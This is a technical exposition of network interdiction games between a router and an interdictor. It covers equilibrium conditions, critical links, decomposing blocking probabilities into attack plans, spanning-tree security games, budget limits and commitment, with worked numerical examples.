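Two harder steps remain. The next section takes up the first, which is to show that some plan of attack meets the requirements for links and paths at the same time. The second is to rule out further equilibria, and for this Dahan and colleagues find an equilibrium plan under which the interdictor sometimes does nothing. Equilibria are interchangeable, so doing nothing must also be a best reply to any other equilibrium strategy of the router. If the average flow on some link exceeded d(e)/p2, the interdictor would do better by blocking that link than by doing nothing. Every equilibrium flow therefore satisfies the attack-cost constraints.

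The theorem assumes a network without directed loops and a positive transport cost on every link. If some paths are free, the conditions on the interdictor still describe all of its equilibrium strategies, but the router may have equilibrium strategies that don't meet the theorem's conditions. A free path has a net worth of 1, so the interdictor may block it every time. The router then loses nothing by filling the path with goods that never arrive, even if this violates the attack-cost constraint.

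Matuschke (2022), in *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems*, removed the restriction on loops. If every link has a positive transport cost, the two programs describe all equilibria on any directed network. Matuschke conjectures that a positive cost on every complete path would be enough, but this seems to need a different construction of the attack plan.

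### Finding the critical links

An operator who wants to protect a network needs to know which links the interdictor might attack, and one optimal solution of the dual may not include all of them. In the counterexample, the interdictor can block s→1 with probability 1/3 and 2→t with probability 1/6. This is an equilibrium strategy, but it never blocks 1→2, which the interdictor does attack in Dahan and Amin's equilibrium.

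Under ordinary complementary slackness, a constraint with slack must have a dual value of zero, but a tight constraint can have a dual value of zero too, which is how 1→2 gets overlooked. In a strictly complementary pair of solutions, every tight constraint has a positive dual value, and every path whose dual values add up to exactly w(P) carries flow. Goldman and Tucker proved that such a pair exists, and there are efficient methods for finding one.

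Dahan and colleagues show that one strictly complementary pair is enough to identify every link that the interdictor attacks in at least one equilibrium and every path that the router uses in at least one equilibrium. These are exactly the links with y(e) above zero and the paths with positive flow.

In the counterexample, a strictly complementary pair sends 1/6 along the cheap path and has edge marginals of 0.2 on s→1, 0.1 on 1→2 and 0.2 on 2→t. Setting all three marginals to 1/6 is optimal but not strictly complementary, because the prices along each unused path then add up to exactly that path's net worth. The only critical links are the three on the cheap path.

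No single cut contains all three. A cut consists of the links that lead out of some group of nodes containing s. Node 1 would have to be outside the group for s→1 to lead out of it, but inside for 1→2 to lead out. Two consecutive links on a path can therefore never belong to the same cut. In another example from Dahan and colleagues, every link has a transport cost of 1 and the interdictor attacks both s→1 and 1→t.

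Spreading attacks along a path is useful when the paths that share its links need different amounts of deterrence. An attack on s→1 deters traffic on both s-1-t and s-1-2-t. If the interdictor attacks s→1 and 2→t just often enough to make the expensive paths unprofitable, the cheap path, s-1-2-t, may still be worth using. Extra attacks on 1→2 affect only that path.

In the counterexample, the interdictor can put the extra attacks on s→1 or 2→t instead, because all links cost the same to block. Lowering the cost of blocking 1→2 from 1 to 1/2 removes that choice. The router may then send only 1/12 on average along the cheap path, and it uses the room this frees on s→1 and 2→t to send 1/12 along each expensive path. All three paths now carry flow, so the prices on each must add up to exactly its net worth. The only solution is an edge marginal of 1/6 on each of s→1, 1→2 and 2→t. Every equilibrium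 attack plan includes all three links, and the interdictor never blocks two of them at once.

But 1→2 is in no minimum cut, because the only cut of the kind described above that contains it is {s→2, 1→2, 1→t}, which has capacity 3.

### A weaker assumption about transport costs

The simpler analysis can still hold when routes differ in cost. Dahan and Amin propose a weaker assumption that allows different links of a minimum cut to have different costs. It requires that, for some minimum cut and some cheapest maximum flow, every path the flow uses is a cheapest path through a link of the cut.

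In their example, the maximum flow sends 1 unit along each of three paths that cost 2, 3 and 4, and each path crosses a different link of the minimum cut. No other path through any of these links is cheaper. Fmax is 3 and Tmin is 9.

Dahan and Amin write that their earlier results also apply here, but this is true only with some adjustments. If p1 is 5, the interdictor has to block the three links with probabilities 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5 so that each path breaks even, rather than block the whole cut with one probability as in the simple equilibrium. The expected attack cost is 1.2, which matches the earlier formula Fmax − Tmin/p1. Replacing Tmin with alpha × Fmax, with alpha equal to 2, would give 1.8 instead.

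The formulas based on Tmin also require p1 to be higher than the cost of every path in the maximum flow. If p1 falls to 3.5, the path that costs 4 becomes unprofitable, and the router sends an average of 2/p2 units instead of 3/p2.

The counterexample violates even the weaker assumption. Every minimum cut includes s→1 or 2→t. The cheapest path through either link is s-1-2-t, but the maximum flow uses more expensive paths through each.

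### Attack costs that differ from capacity

A pipeline's capacity may have little to do with how hard it is to damage. A wide pipe in open country can be an easier target than a narrow one behind a fence. When attack costs vary in this way, the router can sometimes earn a profit in a game where it would otherwise earn nothing.

In the five-link network from the earlier sections, with p1 = 5 and p2 = 2, both players' payoffs are zero. Suppose the operator now fortifies the path s-b-t, so that blocking either of its links costs three times the link's capacity, which is 9 for s→b and 6 for b→t. The link b→t carries at most 2 units, worth 4 to the interdictor, so attacking it would always be a net loss. The same is true of s→b. The router can therefore always send 2 units along s-b-t and make a profit of 2 on each. It still sends an average of 0.5 units along s-a-t, where the interdictor blocks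 a→t with probability 0.4 and the router breaks even.

In the dual, b→t has a capacity price of 0.4, so the router's payoff is 5 × 2 × 0.4 = 4. Fortifying only s→b would have left the payoff at zero, because the interdictor could still block b→t at low cost. Unlike a proportional rise in all attack costs, fortifying one whole path alone can help the router while p2 stays above 1.

In 2016, Dahan and Amin studied an example with two paths, s-1-t and s-2-t. Each path has a transport cost of 2, and blocking 2→t costs twice as much as blocking 1→t. In the equilibrium they found for p1 above 2 and p2 above 3, the interdictor blocks both links with probability 1 − 2/p1, and the router sends a unit through 2→t twice as often as through 1→t. These links form the cut that is cheapest to attack, so Dahan and Amin conjectured from this example alone that such a cut might replace the minimum cut in general.

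The later theorem confirms the conjecture for one class of games. If all paths have the same transport cost, below p1, and p2 is high enough that d(e)/p2 is at most c(e) on every link, then the flow program is a maximum flow problem with capacities d(e)/p2. The minimum cut is the cut that costs least to attack, and the interdictor can block all of it with some probability.

The conjecture is false in general. In the fortified five-link network, {a→t, b→t} is the cheapest cut to attack, at a cost of 7, but the interdictor never attacks b→t in any equilibrium. The conjecture can also fail without high attack costs. In the version of the counterexample where blocking 1→2 costs 1/2, the attack-cost constraint is tighter than capacity on every link. The cheapest cuts to attack cost 2 and none of them contains 1→2, yet the interdictor attacks that link in every equilibrium.

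## From link probabilities to a plan of attack

The linear programs for the routing game determine how often the interdictor should block each link, but not which links to block together. Blocking two links on the same path at once is wasteful, because one block is enough to stop the flow. But the interdictor cannot always avoid blocking links simultaneously. In the five-link network with p1 = 10 and p2 = 2, for example, the links a→t and b→t must each be blocked 70 per cent of the time, so they are blocked together at least 40 per cent of the time.

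An equilibrium plan must attack each link e with probability y(e), its edge marginal, and stop each path P with probability at least R(P). Here R(P) is the path's net worth minus the capacity prices along it.

Matuschke calls such a plan a feasible decomposition of the marginals. It can exist only if every path P satisfies

sum of y(e) along P ≥ R(P),

because the chance of at least one block on a path cannot exceed the sum of the chances of a block on each link. The dual program already imposes this condition. What remains is to find out when the condition is also sufficient.

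If all the marginals in the network add up to at most 1, the interdictor can simply block one link at a time. In general, some attacks must contain several links, and the amount of overlap that a path can tolerate follows from a short calculation. The sum of the marginals along P is the average number of blocked links on P. An attack that blocks three links of P contains two more than it needs, so call these two surplus blocks. Then

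probability of stopping P = (sum of y(e) along P) − (average number of surplus blocks on P).

A path's slack is the sum of its links' marginals minus its requirement. The average number of surplus blocks on the path, meaning blocks beyond the first, must not exceed this slack. If a path has no slack, the interdictor can therefore never block two of its links at once.

### Blocking the first links on each path

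Dahan and colleagues proved that the condition is sufficient on networks without directed loops, provided that the requirements obey a conservation law. If two paths share a link and swap everything after it, the two new paths must have the same total requirement as the two old ones.

The routing game obeys this law automatically. Let m(e) be the transport cost of link e divided by p1, plus the link's capacity price. Then

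R(P) = 1 − (sum of m(e) along P),

and exchanging the ends of two paths only rearranges the terms of the two sums.

The proof treats the links as a partially ordered set. One link comes before another if some path crosses them in that order, and two links that share no path are unordered. The algorithm builds the plan in rounds. In each round, it looks at the links that still have probability left to assign and selects those that no other such link precedes on a path without slack. No path without slack can contain two of the selected links, so blocking them together is safe. The algorithm raises the probability of this attack until a link's marginal or a path's slack runs out, then starts the next round.

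In an example from the paper, traffic takes link 1 or link 2, then link 3, then link 4 or link 5. Links 1 to 5 have marginals 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The plan must stop a path with probability 0.8 if it starts with link 1, and with probability 0.6 if it starts with link 2.

| Round | Links blocked together | Probability | What ends the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.3 | Link 2 runs out, and so does the slack of path 1-3-4 |
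| 2 | 1, 5 | 0.1 | Link 1 runs out |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 0.1 | The slack of path 1-3-5 runs out |
| 4 | 3 | 0.1 | Link 3 runs out |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 0.2 | Links 4 and 5 run out |

Every path has slack at the start, so the first attack can include all five links. The marginals on path 1-3-4 add up to 1.4, which is 0.6 more than the requirement. The first attack blocks all three links on this path, two more than needed, so it uses up the slack once it has been given a probability of 0.3. After that, the interdictor may not block two links of 1-3-4 together, but it can still block link 5, which is not on that path, together with either link 1 or link 3.

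The five attacks have a total probability of 0.8, and the interdictor does nothing the rest of the time. In general, the total equals the largest marginal or the largest requirement, whichever is greater. Since neither can exceed 1, the result is always a valid probability distribution.

The hardest part of the proof concerns paths that the selected links miss. On path 2-3-4, for example, the first link remaining after round 1 is link 3, which the round 2 attack leaves out. The algorithm stops tracking such a path, but Dahan and colleagues show that it always keeps tracking another path that contains all of the dropped path's remaining links and has at most as much slack. Any plan that respects the tracked path's slack therefore also respects the dropped path's slack.

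With arbitrary requirements, the algorithm has to store every path. When each requirement is 1 minus a sum of link weights, shortest-path calculations can replace the stored paths, and the running time is polynomial. The number of different attacks also stays small. For a network with 12 nodes and 30 links, the bound in the paper is 181.

### Averaging over cuts

Matuschke found out exactly how far this result extends. The theorem covers any finite collection of elements and any family of sets of these elements, which play the role of links and paths. A cut is then a set of elements that meets every path. The family has the weak max-flow min-cut property if the maximum flow equals the capacity of a minimum cut for every choice of capacities. An equivalent definition uses the polyhedron of nonnegative weights that add up to at least 1 along every path: each of its corners must have only weights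 of 0 and 1, so that every corner is a cut. (The stronger version of the property also requires a whole-number maximum flow whenever the capacities are whole numbers.)

Matuschke's theorem states that the condition on the marginals is sufficient for all requirements of the form 1 minus a sum of link weights if and only if the family has the weak max-flow min-cut property. The paths from s to t in a directed network have this property, with or without loops.

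To construct a plan, add the two numbers attached to each link:

l(e) = y(e) + m(e).

The condition on the marginals means that these sums total at least 1 along every path. The numbers l(e) therefore lie in the polyhedron whose corners are cuts, so they equal a weighted average of cuts, possibly plus an excess on some links. Suppose for simplicity that there is no excess. The interdictor then proceeds in two steps.

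1. Draw a cut at random, using the weights in the average as probabilities. Link e belongs to this cut with probability l(e).
2. Draw a number between 0 and 1, and keep link e in the attack only if the number is below y(e)/l(e).

The interdictor blocks link e with probability l(e) × y(e)/l(e) = y(e), as required. The cut always contains a link of P, so the attack can miss P only if the second step removes such a link. Link e is in the cut but not in the attack with probability l(e) − y(e) = m(e). The probability of missing P is therefore at most the sum of m(e) along P, and the probability of stopping it is at least R(P).

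If something is left over on a link, the two steps may block that link too rarely. The interdictor can add extra blocks at random until every link has the right marginal probability of being blocked, and these extra blocks never make a path easier to get through.

In the five-link network with p1 = 5 and p2 = 2, the capacity prices are zero and m(e) is the transport cost divided by 5.

| Link | y(e) | m(e) | l(e) |
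|---|---|---|---|
| s→a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| s→b | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a→b | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a→t | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| b→t | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The last column averages the cut {s→a, s→b} with weight 0.2 and the cut {a→t, b→t} with weight 0.8, with 0.2 left over on a→b. The second step always removes s→a and s→b. It keeps a→t and b→t if the number is below 0.5 and otherwise removes both. The interdictor therefore blocks the whole minimum cut with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, as in the simple equilibrium.

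If every link has a positive transport cost, y(e) is always smaller than l(e). A high enough draw in the second step then removes the entire cut, so the interdictor sometimes does nothing, as the proof about all equilibria requires. A link with no transport cost may stay in the attack however high the draw is.

To prove the converse, suppose that the condition is sufficient for all such requirements, and take any corner of the polyhedron. Its weights never exceed 1, so they can serve as marginals. Set every m(e) to zero, so that the plan must stop every path with certainty. The marginals meet the condition, so such a plan exists, and every attack in it must be a cut. The corner is therefore an average of cuts. Since a corner is never an average of other points in the polyhedron, it must itself be a cut.

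### A single random threshold

For directed networks, Matuschke gives a more direct construction that needs only one random number and no list of cuts. It treats l(e) as the length of link e and works as follows.

1. Compute the shortest distance from s to the start of each link.
2. Give each link e an interval of length y(e) that begins at this distance. If the interval would extend beyond 1, move it back so that it ends at 1.
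3. Draw one number between 0 and 1, and block every link whose interval contains it.

Each link has the right marginal, because its interval has length y(e). The plan also stops each path often enough. Take any path from s to t and note the shortest distance from s to each node on it. This distance is 0 at s and at least 1 at t, so at some link e it passes the number drawn. The distance to the end of e is at most the distance to its start plus l(e), so the number lies in the stretch of length l(e) that begins at the distance to its start. If the number lies in the first part of this stretch, of length y(e), the link is blocked. The path can get through only if the number lies in the remaining part, of length m(e). Over the whole path, these remaining parts cover a total length of at most the sum of m(e), so the plan stops the path with probability at least R(P).

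With p1 = 5, both a and b in the five-link network are at distance 0.2 from s. The links a→t and b→t both have the interval from 0.2 to 0.6, so the interdictor blocks them together with probability 0.4.

The method also separates attacks that should not coincide. Link costs of 1 each for s→1, 1→2 and 2→t, and 4 each for the other two links, give the path costs in Dahan and Amin's counterexample. With p1 = 6 and marginals of 1/6 on the links of the path s→1→2→t, the intervals are as follows.

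| Link | Marginal | Length l | Distance to its start | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 to 1/6 |
| 1→2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| 2→t | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 |
| s→2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | None |
| 1→t | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | None |

No two intervals overlap, so the interdictor never blocks two links at once, and half the time it blocks none. This is the equilibrium that Dahan and Amin found by hand. If p1 is 10 and the interdictor blocks s→1 and 2→t half the time each, node 2 is at distance 0.4 from s. The intervals run from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.4 to 0.9, so the interdictor blocks both links at once 10 per cent of the time, which is within the limit of 30 per cent.

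Dijkstra's algorithm finds all the distances in a single run. In a network with m links, the ends of the intervals divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most 2m + 1 pieces, so a network with 30 links needs at most 61 different attacks.

The same reduction helps a defender who wants to deter smuggling. In an example from Matuschke, a smuggler earns a fixed amount minus the cost of the chosen path, and pays a penalty if an inspector is on that path. The smuggler won't smuggle if the probability of inspection on every path is at least that path's profit divided by the penalty. The defender can choose the cheapest link probabilities that satisfy this condition and then turn them into a plan, instead of searching over all sets of links.

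Suppose the goods in the five-link network are worth 5, the penalty is 5, and each inspection of a link costs 1. The required probabilities are 0.4 on s-a-t and s-b-t and 0.2 on s-a-b-t. The first two paths share no link, so the defender must spend at least 0.8 on average, and inspecting a→t and b→t with probability 0.4 each achieves this. Raising the penalty to 10 halves both the required probabilities and the cost. Unlike in the ticket inspector's game, the higher penalty saves the defender money without letting more smugglers through.

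### Abstract networks

The threshold method also works on abstract networks, which Alan Hoffman introduced in 1974 to show how little of a network's structure Ford and Fulkerson's proof needs. An abstract network is a family of sets, called paths, each with an order on its elements. The only requirement is that whenever two paths P and Q share an element e, there is a path that uses only elements of P up to e and elements of Q from e onwards. In a directed network, following P to e, continuing along Q and removing any loop gives such a path.

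Some abstract networks do not come from any graph. An algorithm for them may have no information about which links meet at a node, and can only test whether a given set of elements contains a path. Matuschke shows that such tests are enough to find a shortest path and a feasible decomposition in polynomial time. Finding a path through a particular element is NP-hard, so the algorithm cannot compute the distance to every element. It computes distances for a smaller group of elements, and the others are not needed to meet the requirements.

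Still more families have the weak max-flow min-cut property, including the directed cuts of a network. If the players of the routing game used such a family instead of paths, the two linear programs would still yield an equilibrium. The equilibrium can be computed efficiently whenever there is a fast way to find the family's minimum-weight set.

### Three elements and three pairs

The smallest example in which the condition holds but no plan exists has three elements, and its "paths" are the three pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Suppose that each element has a marginal of 1/2 and the plan must stop every pair with certainty. The marginals of each pair add up to 1, so the condition holds. But any set that contains an element of every pair has at least two elements, while a plan with these marginals selects only 1.5 elements on average, so no plan can meet the requirements.

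The three pairs have the same structure as the three rooms in the earlier search game. They lack the weak max-flow min-cut property because, if every element has capacity 1, the maximum flow is 3/2 but a minimum cut has capacity 2. The best plan with these marginals blocks one random element half the time and two random elements half the time, which stops each pair with probability 5/6.

Even when the sets are paths in an ordinary network, the same obstacle can appear if the requirements are arbitrary. Dahan and colleagues give an example with six places and five routes: 1-3-5, 1-4-5, 1-4-6, 2-4-5 and 2-4-6. Places 1, 4 and 5 each have a marginal of 0.4, and the others have zero. The requirement is 0.4 for 2-4-6 and 0.8 for every other route.

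The routes 1-3-5, 1-4-6 and 2-4-5 have no slack, and each contains a different pair of the places 1, 4 and 5. The interdictor can therefore never block two of these places together. But blocking them separately would take a total probability of 1.2, which is impossible. The conservation law rules out this case because exchanging the ends of 1-4-5 and 2-4-6 at place 4 gives 1-4-6 and 2-4-5, which raises the total requirement from 1.2 to 1.6.

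For arbitrary families of sets, no simple test can replace the condition unless P = NP. Matuschke proves that deciding whether given marginals have a feasible decomposition is NP-complete, even if each set has at most three elements and the plan must always meet every set. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which each clause lists three statements, at least one of which must be true and at least one false. Each statement and its negation become two elements with marginals of 1/2, and together they form a set. Every attack must therefore include exactly one of the two, which determines whether the statement is true. Two further sets for each clause, one for its statements and one for their negations, ensure that every attack in a feasible plan solves the puzzle.

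An approximate plan, however, always exists and is easy to carry out. If the interdictor blocks each element independently with probability y(e), the chance of missing P is the product of the numbers 1 − y(e) along P. This product is at most e^(−R(P)) when the condition holds. The plan therefore stops P with probability at least

1 − e^(−R(P)) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × R(P),

which is about 63 per cent of the requirement. Here e without a link in brackets is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

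This guarantee does not preserve an equilibrium. In Dahan and Amin's counterexample with p1 = 6, blocking each of the three links on the cheap path independently with probability 1/6 would stop flow on that path with probability 0.42 instead of 0.5. The interdictor would spend the same on average, but the router would earn a profit of about 0.47 on each unit sent along the path.

### Requirements of other forms

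Matuschke proves that, on networks without loops, any requirements that obey the conservation law can be written as 1 minus a sum of weights, provided that nodes as well as links may have weights. The threshold method therefore also handles the general case of Dahan and colleagues, for which their own algorithm had to list every path.

Loops matter because two paths that exchange their ends may become shorter once any loops are cut out. *Decomposing Probability Marginals Beyond Affine Requirements* (Matuschke, 2023) replaces the conservation law with the weaker rule that, after an exchange, the two new paths must have at least as large a total requirement as the old ones. The condition on the marginals is still sufficient under this rule, on all directed networks and on abstract networks. The proof uses a more flexible version of the algorithm that works in rounds. In this version, an attack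 may miss a path that still has a positive requirement if another path's requirement is so much higher that meeting the second path will satisfy the first path's requirement too.

In the same paper, Matuschke identifies the families that never cause difficulty, whatever the marginals and requirements. For these families, the interdictor always has a plan that stops every path with probability equal to the sum of its marginals, or with certainty if the sum exceeds 1. Matuschke proves that they are exactly the families with no odd ring, which are known as balanced hypergraphs. An odd ring consists of an odd number of elements in a circle, together with one set for each pair of neighbours that contains those two elements and no others from the circle.

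The three pairs form an odd ring, as do places 1, 4 and 5 in the six-place example with the routes 1-3-5, 1-4-6 and 2-4-5. Directed networks can therefore contain odd rings, and the marginals are enough for the interdictor in the routing game only because the requirements have a special form. If a smuggler's profit depended on the whole route in an irregular way, for example through a bonus for using two particular roads together, the marginals alone might no longer determine whether a deterrence plan exists.

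### Spanning trees instead of paths

Many communication networks must connect all their nodes, not just s and t. In a game that Gueye and colleagues studied in 2010, the defender chooses a spanning tree, which is a set of two-way links that connects every node without forming a loop. The attacker chooses one link and wins 1 if the tree uses it.

If all three nodes of a triangle must stay connected, the spanning trees are the three pairs of links. Spanning trees therefore lack the weak max-flow min-cut property, and a minimum cut gives the wrong value for the game. An attacker who chooses at random between the two links of a cut can guarantee only 1/2, but the value is 2/3, as in the search of the three rooms.

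For a general network, let U be a set of links whose removal breaks the network into k pieces. Every spanning tree needs at least k − 1 links of U to join the pieces, so an attacker who picks a random link of U wins with probability at least

(k − 1) / (number of links in U).

The value of the game is the largest such ratio over all nonempty sets U. A cut into two pieces is the special case k = 2. The defender's side of the proof relies on a different packing theorem, proved by Tutte and Nash-Williams in 1961, about how many spanning trees fit into a network without sharing a link. The reciprocal of the value is a standard measure of reliability called the strength of the network. It is the smallest number of links an attacker must remove per additional piece. In *Security games on matroids* (2017), Szeszlér extended the formula to links that differ in importance and in the cost of attack,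 and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the strategies.

Minimum cuts again determine the value of the game if the links are one-way and a fixed root node has to reach all the others. The defender then chooses an arborescence, a directed tree leading outwards from the root. Arborescences with a fixed root have the weak max-flow min-cut property. Suppose each link of the triangle becomes two one-way links in opposite directions, and the attacker can disable only one of them. The smallest cut separating the root from some other node has two links, so the value falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The defender guarantees this value by choosing at random between two trees that share no link, one for each direction around the triangle.

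## What a limited budget changes

In the routing game, players pay for their actions but have no spending limit, so costs lower their payoffs without ruling out any choice. A budget rules out actions that cost more than a player has to spend. For example, an interdictor with a budget of 2 cannot block a minimum cut that costs 3, however much damage the attack would do.

Dahan and Amin extend their game by giving each player a budget. The router, who is the defender, can send only flows that cost at most b1 to transport. The interdictor can carry out only attacks that cost at most b2. The payoffs stay the same, so the players still count what they spend as a loss.

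Each budget limits what a player can spend on a single action, not its average spending over many plays. In the simple equilibrium for the five-link network, with p1 = 5 and p2 = 2, the interdictor spends 1.2 on average but needs 3 whenever it blocks the cut. The router spends 4.5 on average but needs 9 to send the maximum flow. Both can manage with smaller budgets if they act on a smaller scale and more often.

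### The smallest sufficient budgets

An equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium under the budgets if each player's budget covers every action they use in it. The budgets only remove alternatives, and neither player could gain by switching to those anyway. Since equilibria are interchangeable, we can look separately for each player's equilibrium strategy that needs the smallest budget.

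The router's expected transport cost is Tmin/p2 in every equilibrium of the original game, so a router with a smaller budget cannot reach that average. A router with exactly this budget can send a fraction 1/p2 of the cheapest maximum flow every time. The router's budget threshold is therefore Tmin/p2, which is 4.5 in the example. With a budget between 4.5 and 9, the router can also randomize. For instance, a router with a budget of 6 can send two thirds of the maximum flow three quarters of the time and nothing otherwise, which again averages 1.5 units.

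Dahan and Amin conclude that their earlier results hold for any budget of at least Tmin/p2, but at exactly Tmin/p2 there are additional equilibria. A router with a budget of 4.5 that always sends 1.5 units cannot send more, even if the attacks stop. The interdictor gains nothing by attacking this flow, so there is also an equilibrium in which it never attacks. The router then earns 5 × 1.5 − 4.5 = 3 instead of zero. With any budget above 4.5, the router would respond to the lack of attacks by sending more, so this equilibrium disappears.

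The same reasoning shows that the interdictor's budget must be at least its expected attack cost, Fmax − Tmin/p1, which is 1.2. However, the interdictor cannot block part of a link, so a budget of 1.2 lets it block a→t or a→b, which cost 1 each, but not b→t, which costs 2. In every equilibrium of the original game it blocks b→t 40 per cent of the time, so it needs a budget of at least 2. A budget of 2 is also enough, because the interdictor can always attack the two links of the cut separately instead of together.

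### Splitting the minimum cut

This plan is an example of a general construction. As before, the interdictor blocks each link of a minimum cut with probability h = 1 − alpha/p1. Dahan and Amin divide the cut's links into n groups and treat each group as a separate attack.

If nh is at most 1, the interdictor blocks each group with probability h, one at a time, and otherwise does nothing. If nh is greater than 1, the probabilities of separate attacks would add up to more than 1, so some attacks must coincide. The interdictor then blocks each group alone with probability (1 − h)/(n − 1) and the whole cut with the remaining probability. Each link is still blocked with probability h, but the interdictor needs a budget large enough to block the whole cut.

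Using more groups makes the most expensive group cheaper, until the groups no longer fit side by side. The best number of groups is therefore the largest whole number that does not exceed

1/h = p1/(p1 − alpha),

or the number of links in the cut if that is smaller.

An integer program then assigns the links to the groups. For each link and group, a variable equals 1 if the link belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Each link must belong to exactly one group, and no group's total capacity may exceed z. The program minimises z, the budget the plan requires. This is the same problem as loading boxes into a fixed number of vans so that the heaviest load is as light as possible.

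In Dahan and Amin's example, the minimum cut has three links of capacity 1, alpha is 3 and p1 is 5. Since 1/h is 2.5, the interdictor should use two groups, one with two links and the other with one, which requires a budget of 2. Three groups would be worse because the interdictor would block each link alone with probability 0.3 and all three together with probability 0.1, which requires a budget of 3.

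The sufficient budget can jump when the goods become more valuable. In the five-link network, the interdictor can block the two links of the cut in separate attacks as long as p1 is at most 6. Above 6, it has to block each link more than half the time, so it must sometimes block both at once, and the budget it needs rises from 2 to 3.

Dahan and Amin note that the integer program may overestimate the smallest sufficient budget. This happens with five parallel links of capacity 1 from s to t, each with a transport cost of 3. If p1 is 5, the program again allows two groups, and the larger one has three links. But the interdictor could arrange the links in a circle and block a random pair of neighbours. Each link belongs to two of the five pairs, so it is blocked the required 40 per cent of the time. This plan needs a budget of only 2, which equals the lower bound Fmax − Tmin/p1.

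### When the interdictor cannot afford the plan

Dahan and Amin do not work out the payoffs below these thresholds, but small networks are easy to solve by hand. In the five-link network, an interdictor with a budget of less than 1 cannot block any link, so the router sends the maximum flow and earns 6.

With a budget of at least 1 but less than 2, the interdictor can block a→t or a→b, but not both. The path s-b-t is as safe as when the operator fortified it, so the router again earns 4 from the 2 units it sends there and breaks even on s-a-t. The router has no reason to use s-a-b-t, where a unit would earn at most 1 and take up capacity on b→t that a unit on s-b-t could use to earn 2. Since a→b therefore carries no flow, attacking it is pointless. Once the interdictor has a budget of 2, the router's payoff falls to zero.

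In Dahan and Amin's example with three equal links, Fmax is also 3 and Tmin is also 9, but the same budget does more harm. An interdictor with a budget of at least 1 but less than 2 can block only one link of the cut at a time. To block each link 40 per cent of the time, it would need probabilities that add up to 1.2, which is more than 1, so its best strategy is to always block one of the three at random. Each unit then arrives with probability 2/3 and is worth 3.33 on average, slightly more than its transport cost of 3. The router always sends all 3 units and earns 1 in total.

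The table compares the router's payoff on these two networks with its payoff on a single link of capacity 3 and transport cost 3, with p1 = 5 and p2 = 2 throughout.

| Interdictor's budget | One link of capacity 3 | Cut links of capacity 1 and 2 | Three cut links of capacity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 to below 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 to below 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

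The minimum cut has capacity 3 in every column, so its capacity alone no longer determines the payoffs. They also depend on how that capacity is divided among the links, because a small budget is more effective against low-capacity links.

There is a limit to the harm, however. If the router always sends the cheapest maximum flow, at least Fmax minus the expected attack cost arrives. An interdictor with a budget of B therefore leaves the router with at least

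5(3 − B) − 9 = 6 − 5B.

With three equal links, the interdictor reaches this limit at B = 1 because it can spend its whole budget on every attack without waste. If the budget limited only average spending, the interdictor could reach the limit on all three networks, for any B up to 1.2, by blocking the whole cut with probability B/3. An average budget of 1 would leave the router in the five-link network with 1, whereas a limit of 1 on each attack leaves it with 4. An analyst who estimates an attacker's resources therefore needs to know whether the attacker can save up for a large operation.

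### When a smaller budget earns more

Now suppose that the interdictor has ample funds but the router has only 3, enough to transport 1 unit. The router can send a third of the cheapest maximum flow, with 1/3 of a unit on s-a-t and 2/3 on s-b-t. Every attack on this flow loses money:

| Links blocked | Attack cost | Value of the lost flow | Interdictor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a→t | 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
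| b→t | 2 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| a→t and b→t | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The interdictor does not attack, and the router earns 5 − 3 = 2. This is an equilibrium because the router would gain by sending more but cannot afford to, and any attack on this flow would be a strict loss for the interdictor. Because that loss is strict and equilibria are interchangeable, the interdictor never attacks in any equilibrium, and the router's payoff is always 2. A router with unlimited funds earns zero.

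More generally, a router with a budget b1 below Tmin/p2 earns

(p1 − alpha) × b1/alpha.

In the example, this payoff rises steadily towards 3 as the budget approaches 4.5, then falls to zero once the budget exceeds that level. A subsidy that raised the budget from 4 to 5 would lower the router's payoff from 2.67 to zero.

The router's smaller budget helps the interdictor because the interdictor knows about it. No attacks are needed to stop the router from sending more flow than its budget allows, whereas with a large budget the risk of attack has to be high enough to remove the incentive to send more.

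### The value of commitment

A rich router could do as well by committing itself publicly before the interdictor moves. Suppose it commits to sending a fraction 1/p2 of the cheapest maximum flow. The interdictor cannot profit from attacking this flow, and if it does not attack, the router earns

(p1 − alpha)Fmax/p2,

which is 3 in the example. An attack on the minimum cut would just break even, so a cautious router would send slightly less to make every attack a loss.

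The router cannot earn more from any other commitment. If it committed to a flow that provoked an attack, it could instead drop every shipment that the attack would stop, which would save the transport costs and deliver just as much. The interdictor would have no reason to attack the remaining flow, because the original attack already included every link worth blocking. The router can therefore limit itself to flows that provoke no attack. Such a flow puts at most c(e)/p2 on each link e, so its total is at most Fmax/p2.

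In the original equilibrium, the router also sends 1.5 units on average, at the same transport cost of 4.5, but the interdictor spends 1.2 on attacks and destroys 0.6 units. With a commitment, those 0.6 units arrive and earn the router 3. The interdictor gets zero either way, so the commitment makes the router better off without making the interdictor worse off.

The interdictor has reason to doubt any promise to limit flow that the router can break, because once the interdictor has decided not to attack, the router could earn 2 on each additional unit. A budget that the interdictor can verify solves this problem, as would a fixed limit on the supply at the origin. Smaller pipes would not, because in this model a pipe with half the capacity also costs half as much to attack.

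The interdictor can also gain from commitment. If it commits to blocking the minimum cut with a probability just under 0.4, the router makes a small profit on each unit and sends the maximum flow. The interdictor then earns almost 0.4 × (2 × 3 − 3) = 1.2 instead of zero.

In a zero-sum game, neither player can gain by announcing a mixed strategy, because each can already guarantee the value of the game. The routing game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, but this equivalence does not extend to commitment. The terms by which the two games' payoffs differ do not affect a player's best choice when the opponent's action is fixed, but a player commits in order to change that action.

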